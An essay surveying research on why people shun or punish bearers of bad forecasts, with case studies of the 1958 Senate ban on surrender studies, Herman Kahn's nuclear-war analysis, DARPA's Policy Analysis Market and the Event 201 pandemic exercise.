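Unlike a messenger, who reports someone else's result, a forecaster produces the estimate, and a client who dislikes it can look for another forecaster. Earlier research had shown that people trust confident advisers more, apparently because they take confidence as a sign of expertise. Stavrova and Evans studied whether clients choosing between forecasters would still trust the more confident one more when that forecaster's prediction was less welcome.

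In the first experiment, 144 Americans imagined owning a small clothing business and hiring two analysts to forecast next year's sales. In one version, the more confident analyst was also the more optimistic. He was 80% certain that sales would grow by 5%, while the other was 76% certain that they would grow by 1%. The second version swapped the growth figures, so the more confident analyst expected 1%. Participants rated which analyst they would rely on from 1 to 9, where 9 meant the more confident one and 5 meant no preference.

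The average was 6.61 when the confident analyst was the optimist and 5.31 when he was the pessimist, which was indistinguishable from indifference. His advantage in warmth (how friendly and likeable he seemed) also disappeared, falling from 5.64 to 4.78. Ratings of his honesty and good intentions barely changed (5.31 and 5.29). So the confident analyst lost his lead when he was pessimistic, but participants did not prefer the optimist. Both analysts forecast growth, so neither forecast was bad news in the ordinary sense.

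A third experiment, with 462 Americans, put optimism and confidence on the same scale. The forecasts gave the company either an 80% or a 60% chance of meeting its sales goals, and the analysts were either 80% or 60% certain of them. This time clients preferred to hire the more confident analyst just as strongly when he was the pessimist (6.49) as when he was the optimist (6.47), though they still found him less warm when he was the pessimist.

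People in the forecaster's position expected pessimistic forecasts to be received worse. In the second experiment, 133 participants imagined being an analyst choosing between two forecasting methods, one slightly more certain than the other. When the more certain method gave the more optimistic forecast, they strongly preferred it (an average of 7.66). When it gave the more pessimistic forecast, the average fell to 4.60, roughly an even split between the methods. They still thought the more certain method was more likely to be right (6.40), but they expected using it to hurt their chances of being hired again.

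The third experiment put the two sides next to each other. In the table, a higher number favours the more certain forecast.

| Question | More certain forecast is rosier | More certain forecast is gloomier |
|---|---|---|
| Clients: whose forecast would you rely on? | 6.47 | 6.49 |
| Analysts: which method would you use? | 7.79 | 6.82 |
| Clients: whom would you hire again? | 6.28 | 6.54 |
| Analysts: which method would get you hired again? | 7.87 | 5.70 |
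| Clients: which analyst is warmer? | 5.66 | 5.00 |
| Analysts: which method would make you seem warmer? | 6.86 | 4.96 |

Participants playing analysts expected a gloomy forecast to hurt their prospects, but the answers of those playing clients showed no such effect. Stavrova and Evans conclude that forecasters may sacrifice accuracy for optimism unnecessarily. However, the clients were only imagining a business and had none of their own money at stake, which made it easy to be sensible. Someone who has just borrowed heavily to open a second branch may treat a gloomy analyst much as the participants playing analysts feared.

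### Keeping mum

Psychologists have studied the reluctance to deliver bad news as a topic in its own right since 1970, when Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named it the MUM effect, for keeping "Mum about Undesirable Messages". A messenger might hold back for other reasons, such as a quarrel with the recipient or fear of punishment. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to exclude these, so that any remaining reluctance would come from the unpleasantness of the news.

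Later researchers found the effect in many settings, and *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) describes several of them. Staff at an agency for disabled people took longer to pass on decisions to refuse aid than decisions to grant it. People prefer to send bad news electronically rather than in person, and they often soften it.

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people are reluctant to deliver bad news. Messengers may want to spare the recipient, or they may want to protect themselves because they expect the recipient to think badly of them. Given the messenger effect, that expectation is quite realistic. Most early studies supported the self-protection explanation, but they mainly involved strangers, whose feelings people may care less about.

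To test whether people delay bad news out of kindness or to protect themselves, Dibble had 165 people tell either a close friend or a stranger that person's score on a bogus test. He timed how long they waited before telling. They waited longer when the score was low, and the difference was about the same for friends and strangers. If kindness caused the delay, it should probably have been longer with friends. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), which appears to report the same experiment, finds self-protection the better explanation. But people also care what their friends think of them, so self-protection could lengthen the delay with friends too, and the comparison can't rule out kindness.

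Other evidence suggests that kindness does play a part. *It’s More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment with 309 participants in which the recipient contacted the messenger in person, by text message or by email. If messengers mainly worried about how they would look, they should have been most reluctant to give bad news in person. They were equally reluctant in all three cases, which fits better with a private dislike of upsetting people.

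*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports a field test in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. When the message was important, finders everywhere except Madrid were more likely to send on good news than bad, even though someone who posts a stranger's card has almost no reputation to protect. According to *Physicians’ Lived Experience of Breaking Bad News in Clinical Practice*, doctors often understate how serious a condition is because they fear that the patient will lose hope and become depressed.

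People might be slower to share bad news than good news partly because they are eager to share good news. In another experiment, Dibble had 114 people tell a stranger that they had received a high, medium or low score. Their delay and reluctance both rose steadily as the score fell, so people seem to hurry with good news as well as hesitate over bad.

Dibble also studied recordings of his first experiment, and found that messengers questioned the test's validity only when they had a low score to report. This may be kind to someone who has done badly on a meaningless test, but an official who casts doubt on a flood forecast while delivering it gives residents a reason to ignore it.

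The messenger effect and the MUM effect may also reinforce each other. If most forecasters soften their conclusions, a blunt one will surprise the audience. Since people dislike messengers more when bad news is unexpected, the few forecasters who speak plainly may get a worse reception than they would if everyone did. None of these studies tested whether the two effects interact this way, but it would help explain why forecasters still expect a penalty that the clients in Stavrova and Evans' study did not impose.

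### Whether people discount bad news

People question unwelcome information about themselves. Stavrova and Evans cite a 2003 study by Ditto and colleagues in which participants were randomly given a favourable or unfavourable medical diagnosis. Those given the unfavourable diagnosis were more likely to doubt it and took longer to accept it. This could be wishful thinking, but people who feel healthy also have good reason to ask for a second test before believing they are ill, and it would be odd for them to demand one before believing they are well.

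In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked people to estimate their own chances of various misfortunes, then showed them the average person's risk of each and asked for a second estimate. Participants changed their estimates more when the average risk was lower than their first estimate (good news) than when it was higher (bad news). Psychologists call this optimistic updating. If it is real, people could hear every warning and still end up too hopeful, because they would take in the reassuring parts more fully than the alarming ones.

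Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that the pattern is a statistical artefact, and showed with simulations that perfectly rational people could produce it. One problem is deciding which news is good. Suppose a woman believes that the average person has a 40% chance of some illness, and puts her own chance at 20% because nobody in her family has had it. She then learns that the average is 30%. This is good news for her, because the illness is rarer than she thought.

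How far should she move? The odds of the illness are the chance of getting it divided by the chance of escaping it. At first she put the average person's odds at 40/60 and her own at 20/80, which is three-eighths as high. If her family history still reduces her odds by the same factor, her new odds are

3/8 × 30/70 ≈ 0.16

which corresponds to a chance of about 14%. She should therefore lower her estimate by six points. But the researchers compare the true average of 30% with her own estimate of 20%, so they record the information as bad news and expect her estimate to rise. When it falls, she appears to have ignored a warning.

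The opposite mistake can happen with people who think their risk is higher than average. But if more participants think their risk is lower than average, the mistakes will mostly make people look resistant to bad news. Many of the participants who think so may be right, because when a few people have a very high risk of an illness, they raise the average and most people fall below it.

Garrett and Sharot ran further tests in 2017 to answer these objections and reported that the bias remained. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, used the same kind of task with events that are neither good nor bad. They still found lopsided updating, which wishful thinking cannot explain for such events. Lopsided updating on this task is therefore poor evidence that people discount warnings, although people may still treat good and bad news differently. The task also asks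 participants about their own lives, so even an unambiguous result would not show how they respond to a forecast about their country.

### Avoiding bad news, and seeking it out

Information avoidance means choosing not to learn something that is available, even when it could be useful. Deloitte's *Ignoring bad news* mentions investors who left their account statements unopened during the financial crisis. Business ethics researchers use a related term, "motivated blindness". The Notre Dame Deloitte Center for Ethical Leadership's *Great Leaders are Good at Hearing Bad News* explains it as missing contradictory information when ignorance is in one's interest.

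Avoiding bad news is sometimes reasonable. An investor who is certain to hold the same shares for thirty years loses little by ignoring a bad month, and is spared some misery. Avoidance is more harmful when the news could change a decision, as it could for a farmer whose well is running dry.

People usually don't want others to hide bad news from them. The Association for Psychological Science's *GM and the Science of Burying Bad News* describes experiments in which Legg and Sweeny told students that they would give or receive personality test results containing both good and bad news. The test was fake. Students receiving the results overwhelmingly wanted the bad news first, while those giving them preferred to start with the good news. Waiting may be worse than hearing bad news when people know it is coming, so the students' choice differs from an investor's choice of whether to look at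 all.

The public is often eager for bad news about other people. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, a 2023 analysis covered about 105,000 headlines that the news site Upworthy tested on its readers between 2012 and 2015. Negative wording made readers more likely to click, even after the researchers adjusted for the story's topic. *Buffering the effects of bad news* reports that mass shootings and terrorist attacks are among the most closely followed stories.

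Bad news is also memorable. *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’* describes an experiment in which people passed stories along a chain. They recalled more from stories with negative events, and ambiguous events became negative as the stories were retold. So a frightening forecast may easily attract readers. But people can read about a disaster with great interest without believing that it will reach them or preparing for it.

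### Losses that everyone shares

In the lottery, the biopsy and the late flight, the loss falls on the listener and not the messenger. A scientist who forecasts a deadly pandemic would have to live through it too. Like the assistant who won money only if the participant won, she has an obvious reason to hope the bad outcome doesn't happen, so listeners may dislike her less than someone who brings bad news that affects only them. Stavrova's finding that people hardly infer wishes from forecasts of widely dreaded events is consistent with this.

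A forecast of catastrophe could also provoke a worse reaction because it is usually unexpected and much more than two dollars is at stake. If no one is clearly to blame, people who want an explanation may blame the person who told them. But there are plenty of other people to blame for wars and financial crises, and a forecast describes something that hasn't happened yet, so listeners may feel less need to explain it. The experiments on small losses can't show which of these influences would be stronger.

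The MUM effect is probably weaker for shared dangers. People are more willing to tell bad news to someone it doesn't affect than to the person it does, and a warning about a public danger isn't about one particular person. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* offers some evidence from a milder public risk. Participants read articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, and wrote messages telling another person about it. Negative statements made up 36% of the articles and 43% of the messages from participants the researchers had not put under stress.

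Those participants passed on the bad news, but they also increased the share of positive statements, from 9% to 13%, so their messages had slightly fewer negative statements for each positive one than the articles did. They mostly left out neutral material, which fell from 55% to 44%. People who hear a careful account of a public danger secondhand may therefore get the warnings intact but less of the neutral information around them.

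## Taboos on studying nuclear war, surrender and terrorism

Merely thinking about some questions can cause offence, whatever the conclusion. Examples include what a child's life is worth in dollars and when one's own country should give up a war. In the United States, people took offence in this way in 1958 over studies of surrender, in 1960 over a book about nuclear war, and in 2003 over a market for forecasting events in the Middle East.

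### The hospital director

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that its members may not compare it with anything ordinary. A taboo trade-off weighs something sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. In a tragic trade-off both sides are sacred, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. People find such choices terrible but accept that somebody has to make them.

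The researchers told 228 participants about Robert, who managed health care at a major hospital. In half the versions, he could pay $1 million for a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or spend the money on things like better equipment and doctors' salaries. In the other half, the hospital had only one liver, and Robert had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick boy of six. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and thought about it for a long time. Participants also learned what he chose. The researchers combined participants' ratings of the decision (how bad, foolish, unfair, disgusting and so on) into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

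| What Robert was weighing | Outrage after a quick, easy decision | Outrage after a slow, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life against $1 million | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny's life against another boy's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants thought better of Robert for deliberating at length when he was choosing between two boys, but worse of him when he was choosing between a boy and money. They were angriest when he deliberated for a long time and then kept the money (5.71). Even when he saved Johnny instead, their anger rose from 1.51 if he decided quickly to about 3.4 if he took a long time, although Johnny got his transplant in both cases.

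People judge someone worse for having thought hard about a taboo option, even if that person rejected it. This is known as the mere contemplation effect, though Tetlock and colleagues use the name for the thinker's own feeling of being tainted. They treat the harsher judgement by observers as a separate prediction of the same theory.

The penalty was fairly mild. A score of 3.4 is below the middle of the scale and about the same as Robert got for thinking hard about the two boys. Participants also rated whether he should lose his job or be punished, and whether they would end a friendship with him over it. These ratings averaged 3.01 when money was involved and 2.67 when it was not, so most people disapproved of Robert but did not want him to face severe consequences.

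The participants did have a point, because a man who finds it very difficult to choose between a child and a million dollars presumably cares more about the money, or less about the child, than a man who decides at once. But the experiment always paired long thought with difficulty, so it can't show which one the participants objected to. A professional analyst can think about surrender for a long time without finding the choice difficult, because someone whose job is to study it will spend months on it however little it tempts them. Correspondence bias may still lead an audience to hold those months against the analyst.

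Different audiences have different taboos. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked students active in campus politics whether people should be free to buy and sell things such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt orphans. Conservatives, liberals and socialists were outraged, while libertarians were barely annoyed. An economist whose colleagues routinely put prices on things may not notice that a question is offensive until someone outside the profession hears it.

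### Statistics and what-ifs

Tetlock and colleagues also studied two kinds of taboo that don't involve trading money for lives. One is the forbidden base rate, a statistic about a group that someone strictly applying probability theory would use, but that deeply offends a religious or political community. In one experiment, 199 students read about an insurance executive who was deciding whether to sell home insurance in six towns. Fire or burglary damaged 10% of houses each year in three of the towns, and less than 1% in the other three. Some students also read that 85% of people in the riskier towns were Black.

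Students with liberal views on race then insisted most strongly on a single price for everyone, and were angriest with the executive if he refused to sell in the riskier towns. They were no more inclined than other students to dispute the figures. They objected to the company using them, even if they were true, because the cost would fall on people who were already disadvantaged. So people can accept that an estimate is accurate and still condemn whoever uses it, and better evidence for the estimate won't change that.

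The other taboo concerns counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had gone differently. A heretical counterfactual applies ordinary reasoning about cause and effect to a sacred story. For example, if Joseph had not believed the angel and had left Mary, Jesus would have grown up without a father and had a different personality. Christian fundamentalists scored 5.40 for outrage at claims like this, but 3.31 at everyday claims with the same logic, such as that children whose fathers leave early grow up differently. A study of how one's own country might lose a war can cause offence in a similar way, because it treats the country as just as capable of losing as any other.

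These experiments suggest why a calm tone can count as evidence of bad character, though none of them varied how calmly anyone spoke. In the experiment on buying and selling, the students most outraged by taboo trades were also somewhat harsher on people who failed to take a stand against them. One question was about a student politician who would not oppose funding for a group that had invited a speaker in favour of selling adoption rights. People apparently expect outrage from each other, and someone who discusses a taboo subject calmly doesn't show it. They also expect anyone making a tragic choice to agonise over it, and a dry report on 40 million deaths shows no sign of that.

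But calmness is weak evidence of callousness, because almost anyone who had to write a technical report on 40 million deaths would write it calmly.

### The Senate votes against thinking about surrender

On 8 August 1958, Thomas Phillips, a retired brigadier general who covered military affairs for the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, reported that three non-profit agencies working for the Defense Department were studying whether the United States could survive an all-out nuclear attack and keep fighting. He wrote that one of the agencies was studying when surrender would be advisable. Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri, a former secretary of the Air Force, had the article placed in the *Congressional Record*, according to American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment*.

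Phillips and Symington both mentioned surrender as the frightening result of spending too little on defence. Phillips was writing a series about how far the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in weapons, and Symington wanted to show that President Eisenhower had neglected the country's defences. Neither man wanted the country to surrender, but many senators heard only that somebody in the government was thinking about it.

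Richard Russell of Georgia proposed amending a spending bill to bar the use of federal money to pay anyone to study or plan "when and how or in what circumstances" the United States should surrender to a foreign power. The amendment also cut off the salary of any official who commissioned such a study. Russell said he knew of no nation that had won a war after entering it with a plan for surrender. Styles Bridges of New Hampshire wanted the government to fire any employee who had taken part in such studies, which he regarded as a Communist technique for softening up the country. The *New York Times* said in an editorial that a free people could not tolerate "even the thought" of surrendering their freedom, which presents the mere contemplation effect as a principle.

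Most of the anger was directed at *Strategic Surrender*, a book that had little to do with what people were angry about. Paul Kecskemeti, a social scientist at the RAND Corporation (a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force), had just published it. Amrine (1958), in a review of the same name, noted that 184 of the book's 258 pages were about how France, Italy, Germany and Japan surrendered in the Second World War. Kecskemeti's main idea was that a losing side that can still fight has something to bargain with, and that both sides may gain by agreeing to skip the last round of fighting. In the only thirteen pages about the future, he considered whether a first strike could destroy a country's forces so completely that it would give up without a fight, but he mentioned neither the United States nor the Soviet Union.

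The book was not wholly neutral. Kecskemeti criticised the Allies' demand for unconditional surrender, and he thought that in the nuclear age countries would have to expect less from war. Those are recommendations about how to win and when to stop, and could not reasonably be read as a proposal that America should give in. Senator Leverett Saltonstall of Massachusetts tried to turn the debate back to what the book said, but it made no difference. Amrine added that American planners had long prepared for unlikely events, including a British attack from Canada, and that a planner could suggest studying surrender without being a traitor.

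Senators H. Alexander Smith of New Jersey and Chapman Revercomb of West Virginia said that a vote against the amendment would look like a willingness to consider terms of surrender, while a vote for it would suggest that somebody had been planning to surrender. Homer Capehart of Indiana compared the senators' position to being asked whether you still beat your wife. Richard Neuberger of Oregon asked whether the Senate would also forbid the president to paint the White House green if a newspaper reported that he planned to. Frank Lausche of Ohio wished nobody had offered the amendment, but thought withdrawing it now would do more harm than passing it.

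The Senate passed it by 88 votes to 2. The result is weak evidence of what the 88 believed, because a senator who agreed with Russell and one who thought the issue ridiculous had the same reason to vote yes. Time called it "the year's silliest issue". In an experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, participants who had read about the trade-off between Johnny and the money were more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign than those who had read about the two boys. The researchers call this moral cleansing, a way of reaffirming one's values after contact with a forbidden thought, although they admit that the story may just have convinced people that hospitals needed more help. A vote against surrender would serve the same purpose, though senators also had voters to think about.

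Accounts differ on whether any study of an American surrender existed. American Diplomacy says there was none, and the White House said at the time that nobody had spent public money on studying how or when the United States might surrender. The editors of *Air Force* magazine agreed when they introduced Amrine's review in October, but in November they corrected themselves and printed a letter from Phillips. In *More About Strategic Surrender*, Phillips explained that he had meant the work of a third agency, not Kecskemeti's book or a second agency's civil defence study. He had not named the third agency because he had heard about its work in an interview on another subject.

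He still didn't name it, but he quoted a press report of a senator's account. According to the senator, a Defense Department official had told senators that part of a larger study covered the conditions under which either the Soviet Union or the United States might be forced to surrender. American Diplomacy mentions the same briefing. Most likely, somebody did analyse when the country might have to surrender, as one part of a study of all-out war, and nobody was planning to do it. If so, the White House statement correctly described the government's plans but was misleading about what had been studied.

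The ban is still law, and it covers studies as well as plans. An official copy of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (War and National Defense), dated April 2026, includes it as section 3328. According to *American Diplomacy*, the ban has had no practical consequences, so it would be wrong to blame it for any particular gap in knowledge. But the question it barred was a serious one. The civil defence study estimated that an attack might kill between 15 million and 90 million Americans. Phillips argued that nobody could do such work properly without asking whether the country should stop fighting while it still had something to bargain with.

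### Herman Kahn counts the dead

Herman Kahn was a physicist who joined RAND in 1947 and became one of its best-known nuclear strategists. At the time, many people assumed that a nuclear war would kill everyone, or at least end civilisation. In *How Many Can Be Saved*, Kahn (1959) drew on a RAND study to argue that such a war would be a catastrophe, perhaps an unprecedented one, but a limited one. He expanded the argument in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which grew out of lectures at Princeton. The book sold 30,000 copies, according to Wohlstetter (2010) in *Herman Kahn*.

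Kahn estimated how many people would die in different kinds of war and how the survivors would fare. His paper *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960) lists genetic damage, postwar medical problems and long-term recovery among the risks he examined. In some scenarios in Kahn's book, hundreds of millions of people die, and in others ten or twenty million. A table headed "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States" starts at two million dead. One chapter asks whether the survivors would envy the dead. *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005), Edmund Levin's Washington Examiner review of a book about Kahn, reports that Kahn's answer was no. He thought that with enough preparation, most survivors and their descendants could lead normal and happy lives.

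Most people would call comparing twenty million deaths with a hundred million tragic but not taboo, because it weighs lives against lives. However, Kahn also asked how many million American lives a president would risk by standing firm in a crisis. Readers may find this a terrible but necessary question if they think the crisis is about freedom, but if they think it is about national prestige, they will take him to be trading millions of lives for prestige.

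James Newman, who reviewed the book for *Scientific American*, wondered whether Kahn existed, since he thought no one could write or think like that. He called the book "a moral tract on mass murder" that explained how to plan the crime, commit it, get away with it and justify it. Newman mistook Kahn's analysis for endorsement. A 1965 review in the Harvard Crimson found weaknesses in Kahn's approach but pointed out that he neither advocated nor justified mass murder. It said he was trying to work out how a nuclear war was most likely to start, in order to avoid one.

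Kahn (1962) replied in his next book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable*. In the extract *In Defense of Thinking*, he complained that many critics had ignored whether he was right and asked whether anyone should have written a book like his previous one at all. He compared them to ancient kings who punished messengers for bringing bad news. Some critics reasoned that a man who studies war must like war, which he thought no better than suspecting every surgeon of being a sadist. He added that it wouldn't matter even if the suspicion were true, because a sadist can still be a useful surgeon.

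That last step is the weakest part of Kahn's defence. Wohlstetter quotes a remark by the physicist Leo Szilard, which Kahn liked, that when somebody makes a claim, politicians ask why he said it, while scientists ask whether it is true. Kahn granted that motives matter, but thought it mattered more whether the speaker was right. This is good advice for a specialist who can check the calculations, but most of his book's 30,000 buyers couldn't check an estimate of radioactive fallout. For them, the author's motives and reputation were a large part of the evidence.

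Kahn was more convincing about tone. A book on surgery, he wrote, does not caption its pictures "A particularly deplorable tumor", and experts can't be expected to say "heaven forbid" before every sentence. Kahn (1961), in a letter headed *On Thermonuclear War*, added the practical reason that he was writing mainly for military professionals, who would have found him less persuasive if he had kept stressing the horror of nuclear weapons. But his book also reached people unfamiliar with how such professionals talk.

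The comparison with surgery has limits. Everyone who opens a surgical textbook knows that its author wants patients to live, but a reader in 1960 could not be so sure that a nuclear strategist wanted to avoid war, because a few people did favour attacking the Soviet Union first. Kahn also joked about nuclear war. He imagined a president worrying that a war would destroy almost every American city, and suggested the reply "That's not entirely fatal, we've built some spares." He defended such jokes by arguing that horrified people don't analyse or listen well. A critic in The New York Review of Books thought Kahn was probably only trying to be unemotional, but wrote that his loose choice of words had made him seem callous or even sadistic.

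Other critics wanted the analysis kept secret. One told Kahn that a parent in a burning house who can save only one of two children will decide on the spot, and that it would be cruel to agonise over the choice beforehand in front of the children. Kahn answered that a country's choices in a crisis depend on what it has prepared, so thinking in advance can change how many people die. He also thought a democracy could not leave the matter to experts, who disagreed among themselves. The burning-house analogy is a good argument against frightening people who can do nothing about the danger, but voters could support or oppose an arms treaty or a shelter programme.

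Kahn had strong views on such policies, which gave his critics a better argument than Newman's. He wanted a huge civil defence programme, with underground factories and caverns where New Yorkers could wait out an attack. He also wanted the United States to be able to fight a limited nuclear war, and to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. So the book combined neutral analysis with a good deal of advocacy, and the two supported each other. Its forecast that a prepared country could recover was also the main reason to pay for the preparations.

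Kahn's estimates depended on how much civil defence he assumed. Shuttleworth illustrated this in *Closed System* by observing that a nuclear war on earth would kill very few people if everybody had first moved to the moon. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that Kahn's enthusiasm for shelters had led him to overestimate what they would achieve. Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi, whose book Levin reviewed, thought that Kahn had played down the scientific uncertainties. Levin replied that Kahn admitted them so freely that readers sometimes wondered whether his analysis meant anything. A reader could weigh that dispute without deciding whether Kahn liked war, and could also share the fear, expressed in The New York Review of Books, that making nuclear war seem ordinary might make it more likely.

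### Betting on the Middle East

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a government falls by the end of the year and nothing if it survives. A price of 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30%. A trader who has good reason to think the chance is 50% can buy at 30 cents and expect to make 20 cents on average, and by buying will push the price up. The price therefore reflects what many people know, including people whom no official would have thought to ask.

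*Policy Markets*, by the economist Robin Hanson, describes markets that people set up mainly to inform a decision. Hanson helped design one, the Policy Analysis Market, for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He, Polk and colleagues planned to open it for trading in September 2003. Participants would have bet on things such as Syria's economic output and political instability in Iran (Klarreich, 2003, *Best Guess*), and could have won only small amounts. ABC News' *Pentagon Web Site Promotes Betting on Terror* reported that the government hoped to attract 10,000 participants by the following year.

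The designers also invited the public to suggest topics on the project's website, which Klarreich calls a public relations mistake. On 28 July two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, held a press conference where Dorgan gave the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat as an example of what people would bet on. Their letter to the Pentagon, which Scoop's *DARPA's FutureMAP* reproduces, cited an example from the agency's own report, the question of whether terrorists would attack Israel with biological weapons in the next year. Wyden called the plan "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism".

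Roll Call's *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD's Terrorism Futures Market* (2003) remarked that the senators did not really know what the project was about but knew they didn't like it. DARPA cancelled the project the next day. The Washington Times (2003) quoted the agency's director as saying the money would go to "more fruitful pursuits". The economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz think DARPA dropped the tiny programme because defending it would have used up too much political capital.

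The senators' outrage closely fits the theory of taboo trade-offs, because the market would have literally attached money to deaths. A contract on an attack that sells for 10 cents expresses the same estimate as an intelligence officer's secret report that the attack has a 10% chance of happening. The report causes no scandal, but Wyden called betting on terrorism "morally wrong".

The officer, however, gains nothing if the attack happens, while anyone who holds the contract makes money, so it is reasonable to suspect that some of the forecasters want the attack to happen, at least a little. Each of them is matched by a trader who profits if nothing happens, and small winnings would give nobody much reason to hope for a massacre. Still, Wyden and Dorgan had found an incentive that Newman could not have found in Kahn's book.

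After the cancellation, Dorgan (2003) objected on more practical grounds in *The Pentagon's Ill-Conceived Market*, a letter to a newspaper, that the market invited manipulation, for instance by people who wanted to win their bets. A terrorist group might also bet against its own planned attack to make it look unlikely. Keeping the winnings small would reduce the temptation to profit from violence, but it could make this kind of deception cheaper. Traders who knew enough to spot a false price would have a reason to correct it. The objection is about how well the market would work, and a trial could have helped to test that.

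The programme's leaders were hard to trust, and people who have to guess what a secretive office is planning may well assume the worst. The programme belonged to an office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral whom the Los Angeles Times (2003) described as a former figure in Iran-Contra, the 1980s scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. He also ran a surveillance programme that Wyden and Dorgan opposed on privacy grounds. Daniel (2003), in *Hayekian markets reconsidered*, complained that the market's website had five static pages, and that nobody seemed to know whether the market would be open to the public or whether it would trade in assassinations or only in indices of political stability.

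Hanson later tried to measure whether the critics had been badly informed. In a draft titled *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*, quoted in *terrorism futures*, he examined 396 media articles about the market. He compared the impression they gave with six signs of how informed they were, such as their length, how long after the scandal they appeared, and whether they mentioned anyone with first-hand knowledge. But the people with first-hand knowledge were mostly the ones who had built the market, so a reporter who talked to them would hear their side. Later articles may also have been more favorable because the anger had passed, or because nobody needed to argue against a project that had already been cancelled.

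### What the objections cost

The three disputes mixed analysis and advocacy in different proportions, and they did not do equal damage.

| Dispute | Neutral analysis | Advocacy | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender, 1958 | How four countries surrendered; when the United States might have to | More spending on defence (Phillips and Symington); limited war aims (Kecskemeti) | Federal funding for any study of when the United States should surrender |
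| Kahn, 1960 | Deaths and recovery in different kinds of nuclear war | Civil defence, preparations for limited war, no first use | Some of the attention that his estimates needed |
| Policy Analysis Market, 2003 | Prices that express probabilities | The case for using such markets in government | A test of whether the prices would have been accurate |

The senators of 1958 held the country's independence sacred, whereas Newman held life sacred. The senators objected when anybody asked how many lives might outweigh independence, and two of them said in the debate that it was better to be destroyed than to surrender. Newman objected when Kahn asked how many deaths the country could bear. A government facing a nuclear attack can't answer one of these questions without answering the other, so an analyst who takes on the whole problem will offend both camps, and each is likely to suspect him of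 belonging to the other.

The objectors also had different amounts of power over the work they disliked. Kecskemeti's successors and Hanson's colleagues needed federal money, which politicians could take away within weeks or even overnight, before most people knew what the work involved. *Air Force* magazine's correction came more than two months after the Senate voted, and Dorgan's letter about manipulation appeared nine days after DARPA closed the market. Kahn was better protected because RAND had paid for his original study out of its own funds, and by the time he answered his critics he had left to found his own research institute. Newman could damage Kahn's reputation but couldn't stop him from writing another book.

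## Pandemic forecasts and exercises taken for plans

People who prepare for pandemics have been accused of causing them. Critics of the earlier forecasters did not go that far: Kahn's thought him callous, and Wyden and Dorgan thought traders might profit from an attack. In June 2020 the Pew Research Center reported that a quarter of adults in the United States thought it definitely or probably true that powerful people had planned the coronavirus outbreak. Part of the supposed proof was that experts had described such an outbreak in advance.

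It is reasonable to infer that someone arranged an event they predicted if they knew something that only a participant could have known. If a man names the night on which a warehouse will burn down, the police should talk to him, because an outsider could hardly know the date. If he says only that a warehouse full of solvents will probably burn one day, a fire inspector could have told them the same thing.

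### Looking for an intention

People often make the inference without any such evidence, much as some losers in the messenger-effect lottery decided that the person drawing the number had meant them to lose. Some people see intention more readily than others. In *Intention Seekers*, Brotherton and French (2015) gave participants short descriptions of actions that could have been deliberate or accidental. Participants who judged more of the actions deliberate also tended to believe more conspiracy theories. This is only a correlation, so it doesn't show whether a habit of seeing intentions leads people to believe conspiracy theories or the reverse.

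The size of an event also affects whether people suspect a plan. Leman and Cinnirella (2007), in *A major event has a major cause*, had participants read about an attempt to assassinate a fictional president. They were more inclined to suspect a conspiracy if the president died than if he survived, although a gunman's aim is little evidence of how many people helped him. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and an infected animal or a laboratory accident can seem too small a cause for so many deaths. Scientists still argue over which of the two started the pandemic, but nobody would have intended it in either case.

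Stavrova found that people hardly infer wishes from forecasts of outcomes that everyone dreads. This ought to protect pandemic planners from suspicion, but conspiracy theorists remove that protection by naming somebody who would gain from a pandemic, such as a vaccine maker or a government that wants more control.

### Event 201

On 18 October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research group that works on preparing for epidemics, held a pandemic exercise in New York. The Center's *Event 201* lists the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the World Economic Forum, best known for its annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, as partners. It was a tabletop exercise, in which the organisers reveal an invented crisis step by step and the participants discuss what they would do. The participants included business leaders and senior officials. The Center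 invited journalists to apply for seats and let anyone watch online.

*Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap* (Pearce, 2019) describes the scenario of Event 201, in which a virus similar to SARS, the coronavirus that caused a deadly outbreak in 2003, spreads from pig farms in Brazil to every country in the world. Few people noticed the exercise at the time. Full Fact's *Event 201 didn't predict the Covid-19 pandemic* mentions only one major British outlet, the *Telegraph*, that seems to have covered it then.

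Three months later a real coronavirus was spreading in China. Snopes recorded in *Did Health Experts ‘Predict’ New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?* that people had begun sharing stories that health experts had "predicted" 65 million deaths from it. The organisers replied on 24 January 2020 in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise*. They wrote that they had made no prediction and had said so at the time, that they were not now forecasting 65 million deaths, and that the figures in their model did not resemble those of the new virus.

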